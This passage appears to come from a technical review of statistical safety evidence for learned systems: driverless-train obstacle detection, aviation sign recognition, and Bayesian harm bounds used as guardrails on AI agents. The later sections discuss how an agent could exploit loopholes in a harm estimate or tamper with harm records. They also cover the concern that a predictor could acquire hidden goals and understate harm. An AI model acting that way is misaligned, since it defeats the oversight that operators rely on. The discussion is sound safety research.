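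When the method forecast the risk for 90,000 questions from 900, 86% of its forecasts for harmful chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all tests of the highest-risk question, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A normal curve fitted to all the questions, including the harmless majority, underestimated it 72% of the time.

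## From classifier error to accident rate: obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

Levy and Perl leave open how to convert an error probability per image into a failure rate per hour. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, attempt this for freight trains with no staff on board. They conclude that a system using only cameras could miss an obstacle less than once in 10 million hours, even if each of its image classifiers misses 4% of obstacles. This result depends on the assumption that the classifiers' errors are independent.

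### The tolerable rate, per hour and per encounter

The hazard in the study is that the detection system reports a clear track when an obstacle is on it. Safety engineers call the highest acceptable frequency of such an event its tolerable hazard rate. Gleirscher and colleagues use 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to SIL-3, the second-highest railway safety integrity level. They consider this sufficient because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. European railway standards do not yet cover driverless trains on open track, so the figure comes from earlier research. The study covers only speeds up to 120 km/h because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains.

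An extended version of the study, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, assumes that the system processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. If every image were a separate chance to fail, the permitted probability of failure per image would be

10⁻⁷ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹²

Proving this with the zero-failure rule would take about a trillion images. But most images show an empty track, where there is nothing to miss. The study therefore counts encounters, meaning occasions when there is an obstacle or when something like dense fog degrades the images. It assumes two encounters a day, so the permitted probability of failure per encounter is

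10⁻⁷ / (2/24) = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶

Encounters are also a better unit because successive images are nearly alike, so a network that misses an obstacle in one image will probably miss it in the next. An obstacle that is in view for ten seconds appears in 100 images. Suppose the network misses an obstacle in 4% of images. If errors were independent, the probability of missing it in all 100 images would be about 10⁻¹⁴⁰. If the result for the first image determined all the others, the probability would be 4%. The true value lies between these extremes, and testers can measure it only by running complete approaches to many different obstacles.

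Peleska and colleagues state a classifier's error rate per processing cycle, or per image, but multiply it by the number of encounters, so they treat each encounter as a single image. This is cautious if the system gets many chances to detect an obstacle in time, but too optimistic if the obstacle is harder to recognise at the distance where the train has to start braking.

### Six channels that all have to miss

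The proposed system has three modules, each with two channels. Each channel has its own camera, processor and power supply. In each module, one channel analyses images with a neural network and the other with conventional image-processing software. The three modules use differently trained networks and different image-processing software. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels detects one, and the train continues only if all three modules report a clear track. An obstacle therefore gets past the system only if all six channels miss it.

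Gleirscher and colleagues describe a module as a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a rate for each transition between them. It includes faults in the sensors and in the voter, the component that combines the two channels' answers. These faults turn out to matter little, so the probability that a module misses an obstacle is practically the product of its channels' error rates. With an error rate p for each channel, the hazard rate of the complete system is

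(2/24) × p⁶

For p = 4%, adding modules has the following effect:

| System | Probability of missing an obstacle | Missed obstacles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4% | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 0.16% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The result for three modules is about 300 times lower than the tolerable rate. The 4% error rate is assumed, not measured. According to the study, published error rates for both kinds of channel were no lower than 2%. If the channels were independent, even a 10% error rate would keep the result below the tolerable rate, because (2/24) × 0.1⁶ is 8.3 × 10⁻⁸.

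Requiring agreement also means that a false alarm in any channel can stop the train. Peleska and colleagues suggest that better channels would allow a majority vote among the modules, which would cause fewer unnecessary stops. They also point out that adding modules does not make the final voter more reliable. They assume that the voter's developers follow the strictest railway standards, and they leave a redundant voter to future work.

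### Testing one channel by classes of images

The Bremen researchers propose a test to measure the error rate instead of assuming it. The test first divides all possible images into classes according to how the network processes them.

1. Describe each layer of the network as a mathematical function. From these functions, calculate how an image can change without changing the network's output.
2. Put two images in the same class if a continuous series of such changes leads from one to the other.
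3. Keep two images in separate classes if every path between them passes through images with a different output, even if the network calls both of them obstacles.

Peleska and colleagues also separate classes by obstacle type and by whether the network's output is correct. For the conventional channel, a class contains all images that follow the same path through the program.

The test itself is based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random coupons someone has to draw to get at least one of each kind. If a random obstacle image falls into class i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of images needed to cover every class is

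E = ∫₀^∞ [ 1 − Πᵢ (1 − e^(−pᵢx)) ] dx

If there are 100 equally likely classes, testers need to draw about 519 images on average to see every class. If there is also a class unknown to them, with probability p_u = 10⁻⁴, containing obstacles that the network misses, the expected number rises to about 10,000. The testers choose a value of p_u, calculate how many images would almost certainly reveal such a class, and draw that many. If no new class appears, they conclude that none with this probability exists. They then add p_u to the limit on the measured miss rate to get their upper limit for the channel's dangerous errors.

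Gleirscher and colleagues propose this approach because counting errors alone requires too many images when the error rate is very low. But the zero-failure rule also applies to an unknown class, so ruling out one with a probability of 10⁻⁴ still takes about 30,000 images, however much the testers know about the other classes. Testers can, however, use the classes to check whether a test has covered all the known ways in which the network reaches its answers. Peleska and colleagues tried their method for finding classes on handwritten digits because there was no public collection of images of railway obstacles.

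A simpler test is enough to establish an error rate of 4%. If a channel detects 74 randomly chosen obstacles without a miss, the zero-failure rule gives a limit of 4% with δ = 5%. If the channel misses some, a few hundred obstacles are enough. It is harder to justify multiplying six such error rates.

### Do the channels fail independently?

Suppose two channels each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. Now let β be the share of misses with a cause that affects both channels, such as a dark object in front of a dark background. The probability that both miss is then

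P( both miss ) ≈ βp + ( (1 − β)p )²

When p = 10⁻³ and one miss in a hundred has a common cause (β = 1%), the probability of joint failure is about 11 in a million, 11 times what it would be if the misses were independent.

The effect on six channels is much larger. If 1% of a channel's misses have a cause that affects all six, the train misses at least 0.01 × 4% = 0.04% of obstacles, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. This is more than 300 times the tolerable rate and about 100,000 times the rate calculated for independent channels. Halving every channel's error rate would only halve this figure, but would cut the rate for independent channels by a factor of 64. With a 4% error rate, the system can meet the target only if at most one miss in about 33,000 has a cause common to all the channels.

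Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that independence needs evidence. Separate hardware makes simultaneous hardware faults unlikely. Bad weather can affect every camera, but they expect at least one channel to detect that its images are unusable and trigger an emergency stop. To check whether the two channels of a module evaluate images in a similar way, they propose using an algorithm to identify the pixels in each image that were essential to each channel's answer. They then use a chi-squared test, a standard test for a relationship between two variables, to check whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

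Passing this test would not show that the channels miss different obstacles. One channel may rely on an object's outline and the other on its surface, and both can fail if the object is too dark. Good channels could fail the test, because two channels that correctly detect the same obstacle are likely to rely on some of the same pixels. A chi-squared test also cannot prove independence; it can only fail to find a relationship, and a sample of ordinary size would not reveal a common cause behind one miss in 33,000.

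Butler and Finelli raised the same problem in 1993 for systems that combine several separately written programs. If engineers assume the programs fail independently, they can multiply moderate failure rates, which they can test, to get an extremely low one. Butler and Finelli didn't accept independence as self-evident, and to justify it, engineers have to show that joint failures are that rare, which takes as much testing as the complete system would.

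For the train, proving a limit of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter requires about 2.5 million independent encounters in which at least one channel detects the obstacle. This would take a single train 3,400 years, or a fleet of 1,000 trains a little over three years. The fleet could collect the data while human drivers stay in control, but someone would have to establish which obstacles were there, and the networks could not change during the test. Proving the calculated rate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour would take the same fleet about 1,000 years.

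### Why separately trained networks share errors

Channels can fail together even if they have nothing in common except the obstacles they encounter. Let m(x) be the probability that a channel misses obstacle x. If the channels' errors are unrelated for any given obstacle, the probability that two of them miss a random obstacle is the average of m(x)², which equals

p² + Var( m )

where Var(m) is the variance of m(x) across obstacles. Multiplying the two error rates gives the right answer only if every obstacle is equally difficult.

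Suppose each channel misses 1% of easy obstacles and 31% of hard ones, and a tenth of all obstacles are hard. The average error rate is then 4%, as in the Bremen calculation. But two channels both miss about 1% of obstacles instead of 0.16%, and all six miss

0.9 × 0.01⁶ + 0.1 × 0.31⁶ ≈ 8.9 × 10⁻⁵

of them. The hazard rate is 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 74 times the tolerable rate.

Difficulty varies between images, often in the same way for different networks. Recht and colleagues found that the ImageNet networks they tested were more accurate on pictures that people recognised more readily, and Herd and colleagues found that an object detector missed a larger share of people in fog than on clear days. Both results cast doubt on the assumption that all images are equally difficult, though neither experiment measured how often networks miss the same railway obstacles. The ImageNet networks had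 learned largely from the same photographs, so networks trained on separate data might share fewer errors.

Adding different types of sensor works better than adding more cameras. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. In the example with hard obstacles, a fourth camera module would lower the hazard rate to 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, still seven times the tolerable rate. Adding instead a radar that misses 1% of obstacles, whether or not they are hard for cameras, would lower it to 7.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is below the tolerable rate.

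But that 1% has to hold for the obstacles that all the cameras miss. To prove it by the zero-failure rule, the developers would need 300 such obstacles. In this example the cameras miss only one obstacle in 11,000, so collecting 300 would take more than 3 million encounters. Developers can instead place dark objects on a test track at night, but the limit then applies to real traffic only if the staged obstacles resemble the real ones. Some causes of misses also affect every sensor, such as a bend that hides the obstacle until it is too late to brake.

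Gleirscher and colleagues note that the European railway standard EN 50129 allows engineers to use redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults. Because a neural network's errors are systematic, the researchers propose certification under ANSI/UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous products. Their extended report adds ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard that covers failures caused by a function's limits even when all its parts work as designed.

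### From a safety objective to a permitted miss rate

The Bremen calculation derives a hazard rate from error rates. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works in the opposite direction, using an aircraft emergency braking system as an example. A network checks camera images for "No Entry" signs while the aircraft is taxiing, and the system warns the pilots if they approach one. The pilots also watch for the signs, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, with a permitted rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

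An earlier analysis of the braking system had divided this rate among the possible causes and assigned 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the network misses. A flight encounters two signs on average, so Pai halves the figure to get 2 × 10⁻⁴, the permitted probability that the system fails to confirm a sign.

The system checks 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If q is the probability of a miss in one image and the images are independent, the probability of failure is

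Σᵢ₌₇¹² (12 choose i) qⁱ (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ

This equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when q is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵. So a network that misses a sign in one image out of ten would be good enough for a system that may fail to confirm only one sign in 5,000. To check the network, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality with a margin of 0.012 and a δ of 0.1%, which requires 26,393 independent images.

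Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting requirements, as long as developers check the system against them using realistic, dependent image sequences. That check is essential, because a network can meet the requirement for single images while the system fails far too often. Suppose low sun makes 1% of signs so hard to read that the network misses them in 90% of images, and it misses the other signs in about 9.2%. Its overall miss rate is 10%, as required. But the system confirms almost none of the hard-to-read signs, so its failure probability is about 1%, 50 times the permitted value.

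Developers can avoid the assumption by testing complete approaches to signs. For a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ with δ = 5%, they need about 15,000 independent approaches in which the system confirms the sign, compared with 2.5 million encounters for the train. This is feasible because the pilots provide most of the protection, so the target can be much less demanding. The calculation still covers only missed signs. Pai leaves out false alarms and confusion with other signs, and says his requirements are therefore more optimistic than they should be.

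### Guidance for aviation

Aviation has traditionally applied numerical failure limits to hardware but not to software. Its main software standard, DO-178C, requires a more rigorous development process for software whose failure could have more severe consequences. Pai expects regulators to require both a rigorous process and a numerical limit for learned components. He cites a March 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that proposes linking a network's performance metrics to the aircraft's safety objectives. According to Pai, the paper does not explain how to derive a requirement from an objective, which metrics to use, or which values are acceptable.

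Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe how a guarantee for unseen data could fit into the development process. Their report comes from a research project by EASA and the company Daedalean and does not bind future certifications. Developers evaluate the trained model on a separate test set and pass the resulting performance guarantees and known failure cases to the safety assessment. Trying several models on the same test set can invalidate the guarantees, so developers have to control this carefully. They also have to show that the guarantees still hold after they transfer the network to the aircraft's computer, because optimising it for that hardware can change its outputs.

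Cima and colleagues consider it essential that the inputs in use fit the distribution identified during development, and propose a monitor to check this during operation. Fang and colleagues showed that no such monitor works for every distribution, so the developers would have to justify theirs for their own aircraft and its surroundings.

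## Bounding harm decision by decision: proposals for a Bayesian predictor

An operator can't determine from a limit on the average failure rate whether the next action is safe. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose computing an upper limit on the probability of harm before each decision by an agent, an AI system that chooses actions, and rejecting any action whose limit is too high. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, supports a legal requirement to test AI systems for bad behaviour but considers such tests insufficient. Unlike testing, the proposed limit relies on the assumption that the system computing it gave the true account of the world some weight before seeing any data.

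### The most harmful hypothesis that is still plausible

A Bayesian system starts with a list of hypotheses. Each one describes how observations arise and gives every possible action a probability of harm. Each also has a prior probability and, once data arrive, a posterior. Suppose there are three hypotheses with equal priors, and the data have led to these posteriors:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability that the action does harm |
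|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.09 | 2% |
| C | 0.01 | 50% |

The posterior-weighted average probability of harm is 0.77%. If C is true, the real probability is 65 times as high. Bengio and colleagues compare the hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The majority can outvote that member, so the average is not a safe limit. The most pessimistic forecast is a safe limit, but a long list will always include a hypothesis that predicts disaster. They propose using the highest probability of harm among the hypotheses that are still plausible. This requires a proof that the true hypothesis stays plausible.

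### Why the true hypothesis keeps a minimum posterior

Let π be the prior of the true hypothesis and p its current posterior. The proof tracks the ratio M = π/p, which starts at 1 and grows when the data count against the true hypothesis.

1. When an observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies p by P\*(z)/A(z). Here P\*(z) is the probability of z under the true hypothesis, and A(z) is its average probability under all hypotheses, weighted by their current posteriors. The same observation therefore multiplies M by A(z)/P\*(z).
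2. Observations occur with the probabilities P\*(z), so the average of this factor is Σ P\*(z) × A(z)/P\*(z) = Σ A(z) = 1. Statisticians call a quantity that stays the same on average a martingale. If the truth rules out some observations that other hypotheses allow, the average factor is below 1, and the proof still works.
3. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The same inequality limits the winnings of the imaginary gambler who bets against new kinds of failure.
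4. With probability at least 1 − δ, M therefore stays below 1/δ at all times, and p stays above δπ.

The true hypothesis is then among those with a posterior of at least δπ, so

P( harm | action, truth ) ≤ max P( harm | action, h ), over all h with a posterior of at least δπ

In the example, π is one third. With δ = 5%, the floor δπ is 1.7%, which excludes C, and the bound is 2%. With δ = 1%, the floor is 0.33%, which keeps C, and the bound is 50%. An operator who accepts a 5% probability of harm would allow the action with δ = 5% and refuse it with δ = 1%.

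A simpler version of the bound has no floor and divides the largest product of posterior and harm probability by δπ. Here it gives 30% for δ = 5% and an uninformative 150% for δ = 1%. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the posterior of the truth falls to about δπ with probability δ, so no floor much higher than δπ is valid in general.

For i.i.d. data, the posterior of the true hypothesis provably approaches 1. From some point on, the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm probability gives a valid limit. In the example, this hypothesis is C, and the limit is 50%. But the proof does not specify how many observations this takes, so it provides no δ for a particular set of data.

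### What the assumption about the prior does

The floor holds at all times and doesn't depend on the action, so a single δ covers every decision the system makes. The data don't have to be i.i.d., and the system's actions may influence what it observes next, as long as the true hypothesis describes this influence. The Bayesian bound avoids Vovk's impossibility theorem for per-input guarantees by assuming the truth is one of the listed hypotheses.

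In a Bayesian system, a world with the hidden change from Vovk's proof is one of the hypotheses. It fits the data as well as the truth does, so the ratio of their posteriors always equals the ratio of their priors. The bound accounts for this hypothesis only when its posterior is above the floor. Otherwise, the only justification for leaving it out is the assumption that the truth had a higher prior.

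If the true hypothesis is not among those the system considers, the posterior can strongly favor a false one. Suppose a coin is fair, but the system considers only two hypotheses, that heads comes up 60% of the time or 40% of the time. After 150 tosses, having 12 more heads than tails is ordinary, and it makes the first hypothesis 130 times as probable as the second. Later tosses will reverse this, and Bengio and colleagues show that in such a case the posterior swings between the two hypotheses forever.

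Even if the truth is on the list, nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so the developer has to guess a minimum for its prior. Keeping every hypothesis whose posterior is at least δ times its own prior would avoid the guess, and the set would still contain the truth with probability 1 − δ. But the set would also contain every far-fetched hypothesis that the data have not contradicted, including some that predict disaster.

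The size of the prior also determines how much data the system needs. Suppose an action never does harm, but a rival hypothesis with the same prior gives it a harm probability of 10⁻⁴. Each harmless trial makes the rival slightly less probable, and it falls below the floor after about

n ≈ ln( 1/(δπ) ) / 10⁻⁴

trials. With only these two hypotheses and δ = 5%, this is about 37,000 trials, compared with 30,000 under the zero-failure rule. If the prior halves with every bit needed to describe a hypothesis and the truth takes 1,000 bits, it is 7 million. The Bayesian method needs less data than counting only if the hypotheses connect harm with something the system observes more often. A hypothesis about tyre grip, for example, makes predictions about every braking manoeuvre as well as about collisions.

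### A machine that explodes when it pays too much

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten features, each either active or inactive. A lever's average payout is the number of its active features that appear on a secret list, and each payout also includes random noise. The agent knows the features but not the list, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 hypotheses, all equally probable at first. The game lasts up to 25 rounds, but it ends early if a payout exceeds a fixed limit, which makes the machine explode. The setting imitates a conflict between profit and safety, because the agent prefers levers with high payouts and high payouts can cause an explosion.

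Before each round, a guardrail blocked every lever whose estimated probability of exploding was above a cut-off. The results, averaged over 10,000 games, depended strongly on the floor. With a very low floor, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little. With a high floor, it blocked very little, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate floors, it performed much like a guardrail based on the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward.

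Only very low floors have a useful guarantee. The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so δ = 5% requires a floor below 0.005%. At a floor of 0.1%, the theorem no longer guarantees anything. In a separate run without a guardrail, high floors gave valid limits more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the less dangerous levers. For levers with a 50% chance of an explosion, the estimate was usually too low.

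Small risks from individual decisions also add up. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions with a 10% probability of harm each have a 93% chance of causing harm at least once. Even a guardrail that knew the secret list allowed many explosions when the cut-off was 10%. An operator who wants to limit the risk for a whole day therefore has to divide that limit among all the day's decisions.

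### Defining harm and computing the bound

The calculation treats harm as an event that either happens or does not, but Bengio and colleagues leave to future work how the system would get data about it. The data would be records, which can differ from what happened. Suppose one hypothesis predicts harm and another predicts recorded harm. As long as the records are correct, both fit the data equally well, so more data cannot separate them. A low enough floor keeps both hypotheses. If the hypothesis that predicts harm also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt at tampering.

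A forum post with the same title as the paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, acknowledges that getting the harm estimates would require solving "eliciting latent knowledge", the open problem of getting a model to report what it has learned about the world when people cannot check the answer. The post describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than "a formal proof of safety".

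Computation is another obstacle, because no computer can update a posterior over every plausible account of the world. A neural network would have to estimate the posterior and search for the worst plausible hypothesis. In the 2019 benchmark, approximate Bayesian networks became less well calibrated when the inputs changed. The floor makes the bound sensitive to such errors. If a network estimated the posterior of C as 0.3% instead of 1%, C would fall below the floor of 0.33%, and the bound would drop from 50% to 2%. Bengio and colleagues also ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the estimate. A talk announced on the GS AI seminars page *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds* raises the possibility that training itself could create loopholes that make harm look less likely.

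*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the 2024 paper, calls it technically careful but asks whether anyone can enforce the conditions of such a guarantee without assuming what the guarantee is meant to establish. The question applies to the prior, because a developer who sets the floor must assume that the system will not discard the true hypothesis as too improbable.

### A predictor without a stake in the outcome

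*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the concern that the network approximating the posterior could develop its own goals during training and then understate the harm of actions that serve them. The paper's design, Scientist AI, is a project of LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. Its main component is a predictor that estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language and must be trained according to three rules.

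- The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Most texts count only as evidence that somebody wrote them, and the predictor has to estimate whether their claims are true.
- The training loss is zero for exactly one predictor, the one whose answers equal the Bayesian posterior.
- Training never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. The predictor may forecast those effects, but they do not feed back into the same training run.

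A separate program acts as the guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the answer raises the log-odds by at least a threshold amount. For example, a rise in probability from 0.1% to 0.5% raises the log-odds by 1.6.

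The new guardrail uses the posterior average instead of the worst plausible hypothesis. For hypotheses A, B and C, a perfect predictor would report 0.77%, even if C were true. The 2026 argument also uses the posterior to judge whether a predictor is dangerous, so it does not bound the probability of harm under the true hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not establish whether the available data are enough for the posterior to assess the relevant hazards correctly.

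### The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor

The main theorem of 2026 concerns the outcome of training. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. For a rare harm, a limit of 0.7 allows the probability to double. The theorem states that

P( training produces a dangerous predictor ) ≤ C × R

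All possible predictors can be sorted into bands with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band at random initialisation, and C is the largest factor by which training may raise that share within a band. After training, the dangerous share in every band is therefore at most C × R, and so is the overall probability of a dangerous predictor. For example, if R = 10⁻⁹ and C = 1,000, the limit is 10⁻⁶.

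Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot can gradually damage the mental health of 100 users only if its guardrail misjudges 100 critical messages per user. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C to be small because training does not reward predictors for causing harm.

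Bengio and colleagues present the figure as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But one network judges all 10,000 messages, so a single flaw in it can cause every error, just as a dark obstacle can make all six channels of a driverless train fail. If 1% of the networks in a band fail to recognise a certain kind of manipulation, and that failure is enough to let the harm happen, R is at least 1%. They concede that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

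They also say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. They propose searching for dangerous predictors in narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Direct sampling helps little because a randomly initialised network practically never has a loss as low as a trained one.

The theorem itself needs only a finite C and a training process that cannot reach predictors ruled out at the start. The wider safety argument needs further assumptions:

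- The hypotheses include a correct model of the world with a positive prior. Bengio and colleagues argue that language, mathematics and computer code can express every known scientific model. This supports a positive prior, but the prior of a model that describes the whole world could be extremely small.
- The mechanisms that govern future events are the same as those that governed past ones.
- A perfect posterior would be safe behind the guardrail over the whole period of use. The threshold for single answers does not ensure this. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases added up, the odds would grow by a factor of 22,000.

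The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, or errors caused by too little data or computing power. A residual risk bound would have to include those errors, since they harm users whether or not the predictor has a hidden goal.

LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the chance of producing a dangerous system as "extremely small" under the stated conditions, although the theorem gives no number. It also says that the case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. The paper reports no experiments. As one possible test, Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining an existing language model with the new objective and data format and checking whether it becomes safer and more accurate. The proposed predictor would not start from such a model.
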